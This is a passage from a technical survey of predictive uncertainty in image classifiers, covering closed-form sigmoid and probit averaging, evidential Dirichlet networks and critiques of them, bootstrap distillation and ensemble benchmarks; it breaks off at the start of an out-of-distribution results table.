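The remedy is to replace the exponential with a function that stays between 0 and 1, either the sigmoid or the normal cumulative function Φ. The classifier applies this function to each logit and divides by the sum. Galy-Fajou and colleagues had used the same combination of sigmoids in their logistic-softmax, but their predictions still required sampling. For the sigmoid, the closed form is

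qₖ = sigmoid(mₖ / √(1 + πvₖ/8)), pₖ ≈ qₖ / Σⱼ qⱼ.

For Φ, the exact average for each class is qₖ = Φ(mₖ/√(1 + vₖ)). Both formulas need only the mean and variance of each logit, so computation grows in proportion to K.

Suppose two classes have mean logits of 2 and −2. Without uncertainty, their sigmoids are 0.88 and 0.12, which already sum to one and so are the class probabilities. With a variance of 4, the formula divides both means by 1.60, giving 1.25 and −1.25, and the averaged sigmoids are 0.78 and 0.22. The shared variance no longer cancels, because it pulls every sigmoid towards one half. As the variance grows without limit, all K sigmoids approach one half and each class's probability approaches 1/K.

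### From two moments to a Dirichlet

A Dirichlet distribution can be recovered from the mean and the mean square of its probabilities. If Pₖ is the uncertain probability of class k, the sum of the concentration parameters is

α₀ = (E[Pₖ] − E[Pₖ²]) / (E[Pₖ²] − E[Pₖ]²).

For a true Dirichlet distribution, every class gives the same α₀. For the approximated moments the values differ, so Mucsányi and colleagues take their geometric mean. They then multiply α₀ by the mean probabilities to get each class's parameter, so the Dirichlet has exactly the closed-form mean. The mean squares also have formulas, which are exact for Φ and approximate for the sigmoid. GPD also matches moments, but before training instead of at prediction time.

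In the two-class example, the result is Dir(1.29, 0.37) when the logits have variance 4 and Dir(18.2, 2.7) when they have variance 0.25. The means are similar, 0.78 and 0.87, but α₀ rises from 1.7 to 20.9, so one more label would change the first prediction far more than the second. Standard Dirichlet formulas then give the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy without sampling.

Hobbhahn and colleagues use a Dirichlet from the Laplace bridge for another purpose, deciding how many classes to list for an image. The list starts with the most probable class and adds the next most probable as long as the distributions of their probabilities overlap. For some photographs of a laptop, it includes both "notebook" and "laptop". On ImageNet, a DenseNet's single best guess was right for 74.4% of images, while the lists, which averaged 1.7 classes, contained the right class for 79.7%. Longer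 lists contain the right class more often, so this gain alone does not show that the uncertainty is accurate.

### The ImageNet tests

Mucsányi and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with a softmax and trained it for 50 more epochs with each activation. The Gaussians came from SNGP, last-layer Laplace or a heteroscedastic classifier, which learns the variance of each logit as an extra output. The next table shows the ECE of the two Laplace models with different ways of averaging, over five training runs.

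| Averaging method | Sigmoid | Normal cumulative function |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.0101 | 0.0114 |
| 10 samples | 0.0165 | 0.0112 |
| 100 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0118 |

With Φ, the differences are within the variation between runs. With the sigmoid, the closed form has a clearly lower ECE, but it cannot approximate the average better than a very large sample does. The ECE is the same with 100 and 1,000 samples, which suggests that sampling has converged by 100. The closed form's error must therefore happen to correct some of the model's own miscalibration, and it may not do so elsewhere.

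A direct test of the approximation used a small vision transformer on ImageNet, with 10,000 samples as the reference. The mean Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference was 0.006 for both new closed forms, 0.033 for the mean-field approximation and 1.79 for the Laplace bridge. The test compared each formula with samples from a model that uses that formula's activation, so the new method's accuracy comes partly from using an activation that is easier to average.

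The Dirichlet distributions were slightly better than single probability vectors at detecting corrupted images. For the sigmoid Laplace model and the mildest level of corruption, the epistemic part of the Dirichlet's entropy had an AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.635 for the entropy of the closed-form prediction and 0.632 for the best score from 1,000 samples. The Dirichlet scores were also highest for the two other models in this comparison, by 0.003 and 0.007. Even the best score separated corrupted images from clean ones poorly. Mildly corrupted photographs are often still easy to recognise, so a good classifier can still be confident about them.

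### New loss or closed form?

The new activations are also trained with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the log losses. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is lower when the sigmoid is high for "cat" and low for each of the other 999 classes. This helps the closed form avoid the underconfidence that can occur in the logistic-softmax when many sigmoids stay near one half.

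The training loss improves some networks even without a Gaussian over the logits. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a log loss of 0.937 with a softmax, 0.915 with sigmoids and 0.935 with Φ. The sigmoid's gain of 0.022 therefore comes from training alone, while the difference for Φ is too small to distinguish from chance. Comparisons between a sigmoid model and a softmax model mix the effect of training with that of the closed form. Only comparisons within one trained model, such as those in the ECE table, isolate the closed form, and they show that it avoids sampling without harming calibration.

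The sigmoid had mixed results in further experiments. The table shows log loss for the small vision transformer on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Data | Source of the Gaussian | Softmax | Sigmoid | Normal cumulative function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Laplace | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet | Heteroscedastic | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.791 |
| ImageNet | SNGP | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.770 |
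| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.922 | 0.942 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | Heteroscedastic | 0.985 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Φ beat the softmax in all six cases, and the sigmoid in only three. These results favour Φ if a user is free to choose the activation, but they don't show how much of its advantage comes from the loss.

### Where the closed form goes wrong

The closed form divides the average of each activation by the average of their sum, whereas the correct probability is the average of each activation divided by the sum. The two are equal when the sum is the same in every draw. Mucsányi and colleagues bound the error of the sigmoid version by two terms. The first shrinks as the variance of the summed sigmoids shrinks, and the second comes from the probit approximation and does not grow with the number of classes. The proof requires the means and variances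 of the logits to stay within a fixed range, which was roughly true of the models they examined.

Correlations between logits affect the variance of the sum, but the closed form ignores them. In the two-class example, it gives 0.777 for every correlation, while the exact average varies:

| Correlation between the logits | Variance of the summed sigmoids | Exact probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
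| −1 | zero | 0.775 |
| 0 | moderate | 0.797 |
| +1 | large | 0.834 |

The probit part of the bound can be large even though it does not grow with the number of classes. For a logit with mean −10 and variance 4, the probit approximation gives an average sigmoid of 0.0020, six times the true value of 0.0003. This error hardly matters for one class, but it adds up over many. With 999 such classes and a top class with mean 5 and the same variance, the closed form gives the top class a probability of 0.33, while exact averages for each class would give 0.75. The small divergence measured on ImageNet suggests that such extreme cases are rare there. Φ avoids this error because its averages are exact, but the proof of the bound does not cover Φ.

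The Dirichlet distribution loses the correlations as well. If a classifier is unsure whether a photograph shows a dog, the probabilities of two similar breeds should rise and fall together. But in a Dirichlet distribution, a higher probability for one class always goes with lower expected probabilities for all the others.

Some evidence suggests that correlations matter in practice. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) uses sampling with a full covariance matrix because Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that it was more accurate and better calibrated than the probit approximation or the Laplace bridge. That comparison predates the new activations, which also require further training. For an already trained softmax network, the options in practice are still sampling and the mean-field approximation.

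## Can a network learn to output a Dirichlet distribution directly?

The closed-form method in the previous section builds a Dirichlet distribution from the mean and variance of each logit, but the variances must come from another method. Evidential networks instead output the K concentration parameters directly. One forward pass gives both the class probabilities αₖ/α₀ and the total α₀, which measures how much evidence supports them. An ensemble of ten networks offers similar information but needs ten passes.

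### From logits to evidence

Most evidential networks compute ordinary logits and turn each logit zₖ into a non-negative number eₖ, the evidence for class k. The usual conversions are ReLU, max(0, zₖ), the exponential, exp(zₖ), and softplus, log(1 + exp(zₖ)). The concentration parameters are then

αₖ = eₖ + 1.

An input with no evidence for any class gets Dir(1, …, 1), under which all probability vectors are equally plausible. Vacuity, the usual measure of ignorance in these models, is the number of classes divided by the total concentration, K/α₀. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows. With three classes, Dir(100,100,100) and Dir(298,1,1) both have a vacuity of 0.01, because vacuity does not depend on how the evidence is divided among the classes.

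For example, the exponential turns logits of (4, 1, 0) into Dir(55.6, 3.7, 2.0), with a top probability of 0.91 and a vacuity of 0.05. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives Dir(1.37, 1.02, 1.01), with a top probability of 0.40 and a vacuity of 0.88. A softmax would return the same probabilities in both cases, because the constant cancels. Evidential networks thus use the overall level of the logits, which a softmax discards, as a measure of evidence. Whether that level actually measures evidence depends on how the network learns it.

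### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales introduced Prior Networks in 2018. These networks train on both labelled examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. With three classes, the target for an example of class 1 is Dir(1 + v, 1, 1), where v is a setting such as 100 or 1,000, and the target for an OOD example is Dir(1, 1, 1). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and output, with a separate weight on the OOD part. The developer must therefore choose the OOD examples in advance, and they may not resemble the unusual inputs that the network receives later.

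The direction of the divergence matters when classes overlap. Suppose half the examples at some input belong to class 1 and half to class 2, and v is 100. The targets are then Dir(101,1) for the first half and Dir(1,101) for the second. The 2018 loss measures the divergence from target to output, which forces one Dirichlet distribution to cover both targets. The best fit is about Dir(0.21, 0.21), which has a lower total concentration than the Dir(1,1) meant for OOD inputs, so a familiar but ambiguous input looks like an unknown one. In 2019, Malinin and Gales reversed the divergence, and the best fit became Dir(51,51). The reversed loss also gives good accuracy without the additional log loss term that the original needed.

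### Evidential deep learning and Posterior Networks

Sensoy and colleagues published evidential deep learning in the same year as Prior Networks. Their method needs no OOD data. With pₖ = αₖ/α₀, and yₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the most common version of the loss is

Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(α₀ + 1)] + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

The squared terms add up to the Brier score of the average prediction, and the fractions add up to the variance of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. Their sum is the expected Brier score of a probability vector drawn from that distribution. With three classes, of which class 1 is correct, this expected score is 0.83 for Dir(1,1,1) and 0.055 for Dir(11,1,1), so minimizing it trains the network to output more evidence for the true class. The last term pulls the output towards the uniform Dirichlet distribution.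 Sensoy and colleagues raise its weight λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs because it can otherwise dominate early training.

Nothing in this loss controls the output for inputs unlike the training data. Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, address this through the formula for the concentration parameters:

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ × p(h(x) | k).

Here Nₖ is the number of training examples of class k, and p(h(x) | k) is the density of that class at the input's features h(x). A normalizing flow, a type of network that models densities, estimates this density for each class. Where all the densities are close to zero, the output approaches Dir(1, …, 1), and the network needs no OOD training data to learn this. The loss is the expected log loss under the Dirichlet distribution minus λ times the distribution's entropy. The entropy term discourages distributions narrower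 than needed to fit the labels.

### Why labels do not reveal ignorance

Log loss and the Brier score reward a forecaster for reporting the true class probabilities. An evidential network would need a loss that does the same for a distribution over class probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no loss can do this by comparing the predicted distribution only with observed labels.

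No loss on a single label can make every forecaster strictly prefer to report their own Dirichlet belief. Suppose one forecaster's belief about the probabilities of three classes is Dir(1,1,1) and another's is Dir(100,100,100). Both give each class a probability of 1/3 for the next label. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for both forecasters, whatever the loss function, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other.

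Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that under certain conditions no loss is even weakly proper. A loss is weakly proper if an honest report is always among the best, though it may tie with others. With two classes, the Brier score of the mean prediction is a counterexample. It meets their conditions for losses that fall as the mean probability of the true label rises, and an honest report always ties for best. The counterexample does not help evidential networks, because a loss that depends only on the mean does not change with the spread.

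Bengs and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which compares a distribution over class probabilities with a label. The natural comparison would be with observed class probabilities, but nobody can collect these, since each input has one fixed set of true probabilities and we observe only labels. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

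### An uncertainty budget

The argument so far leaves open what evidential networks learn instead of honest uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compares them with a reference distribution. This is the spread of predictions at an input that would result from drawing many new training sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. An evidential network should come close to this distribution.

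Without a penalty, the learned Dirichlet depends on whether the method averages before or after computing the loss. Some methods average the class probabilities first and then compute the log loss. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), Dir(8,1,1) and Dir(80,10,10) both have an expected loss of 0.639, so the loss doesn't determine the total concentration. Other methods, including those of Sensoy and Charpentier, compute the loss for each probability vector and then average. The expected log loss is then 0.755 for Dir(8,1,1) and 0.649 for Dir(80,10,10), and it keeps falling towards 0.639 as the distribution narrows to a point. The optimal distribution therefore has no epistemic uncertainty, even when the training set is small.

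A penalty prevents this collapse, but Jürgens and colleagues show that minimizing a loss plus λ times a penalty is equivalent to minimizing the loss while keeping the total uncertainty over the training examples at a level determined by λ, not by the data. The network can only distribute this total among inputs.

One test used a two-class problem with a single input feature, where the true probability of class 1 varied between 0.5 and 0.9. The reference distribution came from 100 resampled training sets. With 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples, the evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from the reference intervals, especially where there were no training data. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 did not consistently bring them closer. A second test trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, varying only their random starting weights. Without a penalty, the methods that average the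 probabilities first produced very different concentrations from run to run. The concentrations of the methods that average the loss were still growing after 15,000 epochs.

### The same answer after a thousand examples or a million

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive exactly what many of these losses aim for. The optimum is

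Dir(prior + v × true class probabilities),

where the prior is usually (1, …, 1). In Prior Networks v is the setting in the training targets, and in Posterior Networks it equals 1/λ.

For the reversed divergence, the target for a label of class y is Dir(1 + v for class y, 1 for the others), whose log density is v × log π_y plus a constant. Averaging over the labels at an input replaces log π_y with Σₖ ηₖ log πₖ, where ηₖ is the true probability of class k. This gives the log density of Dir(1 + vη₁, …, 1 + vη_K), up to a constant, so minimizing the average divergence means matching that distribution. The expected log loss with a penalty of weight λ is the same objective with v = 1/λ. The result therefore applies to the 2019 Prior Networks on familiar data, Posterior Networks, and belief matching, which uses the same loss as Posterior Networks but computes the concentration parameters directly.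 The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed optimum, but no simple formula gives that optimum.

With three classes, v = 100 and true probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the optimum is Dir(81,11,11), whether the network trains on a thousand examples or a million. A Bayesian who starts from Dir(1,1,1) and counts labels at this input would become steadily more certain. The next table compares the network's optimum with the Bayesian's posterior by the standard deviation of the probability of class 1, assuming the labels arrive in exactly the true proportions.

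| Labels seen at this input | Counting labels | Standard deviation | Evidential optimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(9, 2, 2) | 0.123 | Dir(81, 11, 11) | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | Dir(801, 101, 101) | 0.013 | Dir(81, 11, 11) | 0.040 |
| 1,000,000 | Dir(800001, 100001, 100001) | 0.0004 | Dir(81, 11, 11) | 0.040 |

The evidential network outputs the Dirichlet distribution that a Bayesian would hold after seeing exactly 100 labels. Its concentration parameters are called pseudo-counts, but the developer chose their total in advance.

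The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also wrong. The entropy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.64, and a correct measure of aleatoric uncertainty should equal that value regardless of the training settings. The expected entropy under the optimum is instead 0.66 for λ = 0.01 and 0.76 for λ = 0.1.

In 2022, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data if the penalty is too large. Shen and colleagues found that two of the 2022 proofs treat the entropy of a point distribution as zero, when it is minus infinity, and that one of the claims no longer holds once this is corrected. Their theorem shows that the uncertainty does not vanish for any positive penalty. The theorem assumes a perfectly flexible network at its optimum, so real networks could behave differently. But when Shen and colleagues trained on growing shares of real image data, test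 accuracy rose while the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

Posterior Networks showed the same pattern, even though their formula includes the number of training examples. The loss still has the fixed optimum, and the network can approach it by spreading the features further apart as the dataset grows, which lowers their density.

### Out-of-distribution detectors under another name

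Evidential networks nevertheless often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based OOD detectors, which are ordinary classifiers with an extra training term that makes the sum of the exponentiated logits large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. Training an evidential network with OOD data does nearly the same to α₀, pushing it towards v + K for familiar inputs and K for unfamiliar ones. On this view, α₀ is a detection score, and the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to compute it.

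Two experiments support this reading. Shen and colleagues replaced the divergence with the squared error between the logarithms of the predicted and target concentration parameters, and detection was about as good as before. They also varied λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and the smallest values gave the best detection. At λ = 0.0001, v is 10,000, so the network is trained to produce an output for each familiar photograph that corresponds to 10,000 observed labels. This is far more evidence than the network has, but the high value helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

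The additional safeguards in Prior and Posterior Networks proved fragile. The Prior Network's detection depended on the architecture and improved when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalisation. For CIFAR-100, its OOD training images came from Tiny ImageNet, yet its AUROC for detecting Tiny ImageNet images was only 0.616. The Posterior Network suffered from feature collapse, which spectral normalisation is meant to prevent in SNGP. In a version with two-dimensional features, the density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the network mapped unfamiliar images into the same regions as familiar ones. A later variant with one density for all classes had an AUROC of 0.178 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, so it usually gave the familiar images more epistemic uncertainty than the unfamiliar ones.

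### The bootstrap remedy

Shen and colleagues attribute these problems to training only one network. Epistemic uncertainty should reflect how much a prediction could change with different data or a different training run, and one set of weights contains no information about that.

Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, creates the missing variation before training the evidential network. It has three steps:

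1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset, using log loss.
3. Train one more network to output, for each input, a Dirichlet distribution that gives high likelihood to the 100 probability vectors from those classifiers.

The final network needs only one forward pass per prediction. The theorem of Bengs and colleagues does not apply to it, because step 3 compares the Dirichlet distribution with probability vectors, not labels. In the experiments, its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew. Two older methods use the same final step but get their variation from other sources. Ensemble distillation trains the classifiers on the same data from different starting weights, and dropout distillation randomly switches off units in a single network.

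The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five runs, for detecting four kinds of unfamiliar image with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detection score is the epistemic part of the entropy.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network (2019 loss) | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
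| Posterior Network | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation is barely better than belief matching, which takes about a hundredth of the training. The difference is larger on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 0.76 over the four kinds of unfamiliar image, while the first four methods in the table averaged between 0.67 and 0.71. Dropout distillation averaged only 0.59, so not every kind of variation between models is enough.

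Even with the bootstrap, the estimated uncertainty is not fully reliable. Subsets that share most of their examples differ less than independent datasets would. If 1,000 labels give an estimated class frequency of 0.8, the standard error is 0.013, but estimates from random 80% subsets have a standard deviation of only 0.006. Random starting weights add variation between the classifiers, but not necessarily the right amount to make up the difference.

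### A useful heuristic?

Defenders of evidential networks mostly accept the critics' mathematics but dispute its practical importance. Meinert and colleagues argue that users should treat the method as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as an exact measurement. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, adopt this defence for a model of clicks on search results. Their model multiplies the probability that a user looks at a position by the probability that the item there is attractive, and it outputs a Beta distribution, the two-class Dirichlet, for each. They show that their training objective is highest when every Beta distribution shrinks to a point, which is the weakness the critics describe. Even so, in their experiments the model captured epistemic uncertainty about unseen data.

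Jürgens and colleagues partly agree with this defence. Detecting OOD inputs or choosing which examples to label next only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, and a model that assigns a fixed total amount of uncertainty can still assign more of it to the right inputs. They suspect that evidential scores roughly estimate the density of the training data in feature space. The defence therefore works for rankings but fails when a user needs the actual amount of uncertainty, for example to decide whether collecting another thousand labels is worthwhile.

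Another defence concerns the prior. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe high uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data as an intentional design choice that prevents overconfident errors. Such caution is reasonable, but the penalty meant to produce it applies only to training inputs. In a two-dimensional test by Shen and colleagues, belief matching failed to distinguish the region with training data from the empty space around it. A cautious prior also doesn't explain why uncertainty should stay constant as data accumulate.

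### Repairing the training

A more basic problem with some evidential networks is poor accuracy. When Pandey and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100 with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss, its accuracy was about 36%, nearly 40% lower than an ordinary softmax network's.

They trace this to examples for which the network outputs no evidence. Training adjusts a logit in proportion to the slope of the evidence function, and ReLU has a slope of zero for every negative logit. If all the logits for an example are negative, the example has no effect on the weights, even though it is labeled. At a logit of −1, the slope is 0.37 for the exponential and 0.27 for softplus, so these functions still allow learning, but their slopes also approach zero as the logit falls. In a test with four handwritten digits, a softmax network learned all of them, while the evidential network learned only two because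 it output no evidence for the other two.

The problem is awkward because "no evidence" is the correct output for an example unlike anything the network has learned so far, and those are the examples from which it has most to learn. The repair adds a term to the loss whenever the logit of the true class is negative:

−(K/α₀) × z_y.

The factor K/α₀ is the vacuity, used here as a fixed weight. The term therefore pushes up the logit of an example's true class at full strength when there is no evidence, and more weakly as evidence accumulates. Pandey and colleagues also propose an evidence function that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones. This keeps the slope useful at low evidence and prevents evidence from growing exponentially at large logits. They report improvements on four image classification benchmarks, on learning from one or five examples per class, and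 on restoring blurred photographs of faces. They describe this work as separate from the dispute over what evidential uncertainty means. The new term restores learning but does not make the total concentration depend on the amount of data.

### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to an ensemble

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, avoid evidential training because its results depend heavily on the choice of loss, penalty and evidence function. When they trained an evidential network on CIFAR-100 from random weights, training worked if they raised the penalty gradually. Without the gradual increase, accuracy fell to 1%, the level of random guessing, while the average α₀ grew to about ten million. The failed network was useless for classification but almost perfectly calibrated, because it gave every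 class a probability of about 1% and was right about 1% of the time. Its ECE was 0.0025, compared with 0.075 for the successful network. Its large α₀ also meant that its vacuity was close to zero, as if it had overwhelming evidence for a uniform prediction.

Their alternative trains several ordinary classifiers from different starting weights and fits a Dirichlet distribution to their outputs for each input. If the probability of class k has mean mₖ and variance sₖ across the ensemble, the moment formula from the previous section becomes

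α₀ = mₖ(1 − mₖ)/sₖ − 1.

If the mean class probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the probability of class 1 has a variance of 0.01, α₀ is 15 and the result is Dir(12, 1.5, 1.5). If the classifiers agree more closely and the variance is 0.0016, α₀ is 99. The method estimates α₀ separately from each class and averages the estimates, so a single class on which the classifiers happen to agree can dominate the average. For example, a class with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0001 gives an estimate of almost 100,000.

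Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki use the total variance of the fitted distribution for selective classification, where a classifier leaves its most uncertain cases to a person. Across several datasets, the fitted distributions were more stable than those of evidential networks and gave better selective classification. Individual networks are a poor basis for such decisions because their results depend on their starting weights. On a medical dataset, 50 classifiers that differed only in those weights could handle between 56% and 69% of cases at an error rate of 10%.

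Unlike bootstrap distillation, this method runs the whole ensemble for each prediction, losing the single forward pass that made evidential networks attractive. Its classifiers also all train on the same data, so their disagreement does not show how much the predictions would change with a different training sample.

### What a Gaussian process does differently

A GP's posterior variance shrinks as data accumulate, without any special training. For n labels at the same input, the regression formula reduces to

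posterior variance = 1 / (1/prior variance + n/noise variance).

With a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 0.69, as for the observed class in GPD, the posterior variance at an input is 0.59 after one label there, 0.007 after a hundred and 0.00007 after ten thousand. Labels at nearby inputs also reduce it, by an amount that depends on the kernel. With a fixed kernel, an additional training example never raises the variance anywhere. The same is true of SNGP with fixed features, because every training example adds to its precision matrix.

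The conclusion of Bengs and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty requires a prior also applies to GPs. The kernel's length scale is part of a GP's prior, and it may be impossible to tell from the labels that it is too long. But in an evidential network, the setting v determines how much uncertainty remains at every familiar input, however large the dataset, whereas a GP's prior sets only the initial uncertainty, and its influence fades wherever there are many examples. Far from the data, the prior still determines the uncertainty almost entirely, and those are the inputs for which users most need a reliable variance.

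## Which method gives the best probabilities in direct comparisons?

No method is best on every measure. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, give the most consistent results but need several times as much computation. Temperature scaling is hard to beat for calibration on data similar to the training data. SNGP and evidential networks were meant to offer an ensemble's benefits in one forward pass, but both did worse than an ordinary network in a large benchmark from November 2026.

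### What a fair comparison needs

In many published results, researchers tested their own method against older ones. A fair comparison uses the same network architecture and tuning effort for every method, and repeats training from several random starts to show how much of a difference is due to chance.

A fair comparison uses the same training data for every method. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for a new detector of unfamiliar images and 0.883 for a deep ensemble. But the last stage of the new detector was trained on 5,000 images of house numbers, and one of the three test sets consisted of other images of house numbers. The ensemble was not trained on any images of house numbers.

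Unequal tuning can distort a comparison even more. *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) compared 23 methods using a software package of the same name. In one experiment, small networks learned to recognise letters from 1,000 random examples and then repeatedly chose more examples to label. An ordinary network that chose at random had an average accuracy of 0.93 over all rounds, while SNGP had 0.29 and an evidential network 0.18. The training probably failed because the settings did not suit the small network. Bad choices of examples can hardly explain such low accuracy, because the initial random examples were already enough to learn from.

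Each method should also have its own fitted temperature, because an ensemble or a GP layer changes the scale of the confidence as a side effect, and fitting a single number may achieve the same change. The two large image benchmarks described here treat temperature scaling as a separate method instead of applying it to every method.

A comparison needs separate scores for calibration, log loss, error detection and OOD detection. Error detection measures how often a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a right one. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.99 to its 80 right answers and 0.98 to its 20 wrong ones. Its error detection is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but it is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 98.8% and an accuracy of 80%.

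### Deep ensembles as the reference

Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, as the accepted gold standard, and attribute their success to the shape of the training loss. Networks with different starting weights end up in separate low-loss regions, so they agree on the training data but can disagree elsewhere. Most Bayesian approximations explore only one such region.

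Ensembles commonly use five networks, and the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. Hofman and colleagues used ten. On ImageNet, an ensemble took about 25 hours to train, compared with about three for a single model. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble took five hours and a single model took half an hour. Prediction also needs one pass per network.

The ImageNet test may understate what an ensemble can do, because its ResNet-50 networks all started from the same pretrained weights and so probably differed less than networks trained from scratch would have.

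### Results on familiar data

In the main earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-50, and the same methods plus one more on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. They tuned each method on validation data and trained the best version five times, which took about a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics processor.

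On ImageNet, temperature scaling and last-layer Laplace had a far lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the ordinary network. Unlike most of the other methods, both use held-out data to adjust their confidence. However, neither was better than the ordinary network at error detection, where most methods, including deep ensembles, came within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC.

The exceptions were evidential deep learning and Posterior Networks, which were considerably better at detecting their own errors on ImageNet. But they also classified fewer images correctly, and their advantage disappeared in comparisons between versions with similar accuracy.

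Both benchmarks also tested abstention, or selective classification. The score is the accuracy on the remaining cases, averaged over all rejection rates. The next table gives Hofman and colleagues' results, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.916 | 0.993 |
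| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.987 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.991 |
| Posterior Network | 0.879 | 0.989 |

The ensemble is best on both datasets, but it beats a single ordinary network by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, all the methods are so accurate that their scores barely differ.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so its lower score on ImageNet probably comes from rejecting images in a different order. The uncertainty measure may contribute. For example, last-layer Laplace's score rises from 0.916 to 0.922 when it ranks images by top probability instead of entropy, which also depends on the small probabilities of hundreds of unlikely classes.

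### Results on corrupted images

A temperature fitted to clean images can be wrong for corrupted ones. Suppose a network gives many clean photographs the logits (4, 1, 0) and classifies about 74% of them correctly, so the fitted temperature is about 2. If it classifies only half of the blurred photographs with the same logits correctly, its confidence in them is still 0.74. Lowering that to 0.5 would take a temperature of about 5. In practice, the logits usually shrink as images get worse, which lowers the confidence, but not necessarily by enough.

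*Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), the standard study of this problem, tracked accuracy and calibration as corruption grew more severe. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, ensembles degraded most gradually, while a network calibrated on clean data could still be confident in wrong predictions. Ensembles have an advantage because their members tend to disagree more about corrupted images, which lowers the average confidence without new labels.

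GP layers improve calibration but don't stop it from worsening when images are corrupted. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 images, ECE grew five- to sixfold for both SNGP and an ordinary network, although SNGP remained better calibrated.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the effect of image corruption on calibration depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, even the mildest corruption clearly worsened the ECE of the ordinary network and of a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network. On ImageNet, the same level of corruption had little effect on ECE, and evidential deep learning and the shallow ensemble became better calibrated.

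The improvement may only mean that these methods were underconfident on clean images, like the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested. The ECE comparison also covers only the mildest of five corruption levels, so it does not show that the methods stay calibrated on ImageNet under severe corruption.

Error detection held up better, at least on ImageNet. At the highest level of corruption, accuracy there fell below 25%, but wrong predictions still had higher uncertainty than right ones almost as often as before for every method except one built only for out-of-distribution detection. On CIFAR-10, error detection deteriorated along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the wide variety of photographs in ImageNet explains the difference.

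### Results on unfamiliar images

Hofman and colleagues tested OOD detection with two kinds of unfamiliar image. "Near" images resemble the training data but show other classes, as CIFAR-100 images do for a network trained on CIFAR-10. "Far" images, such as photographs of surface textures, differ more from the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
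|---|---|---|---|---|
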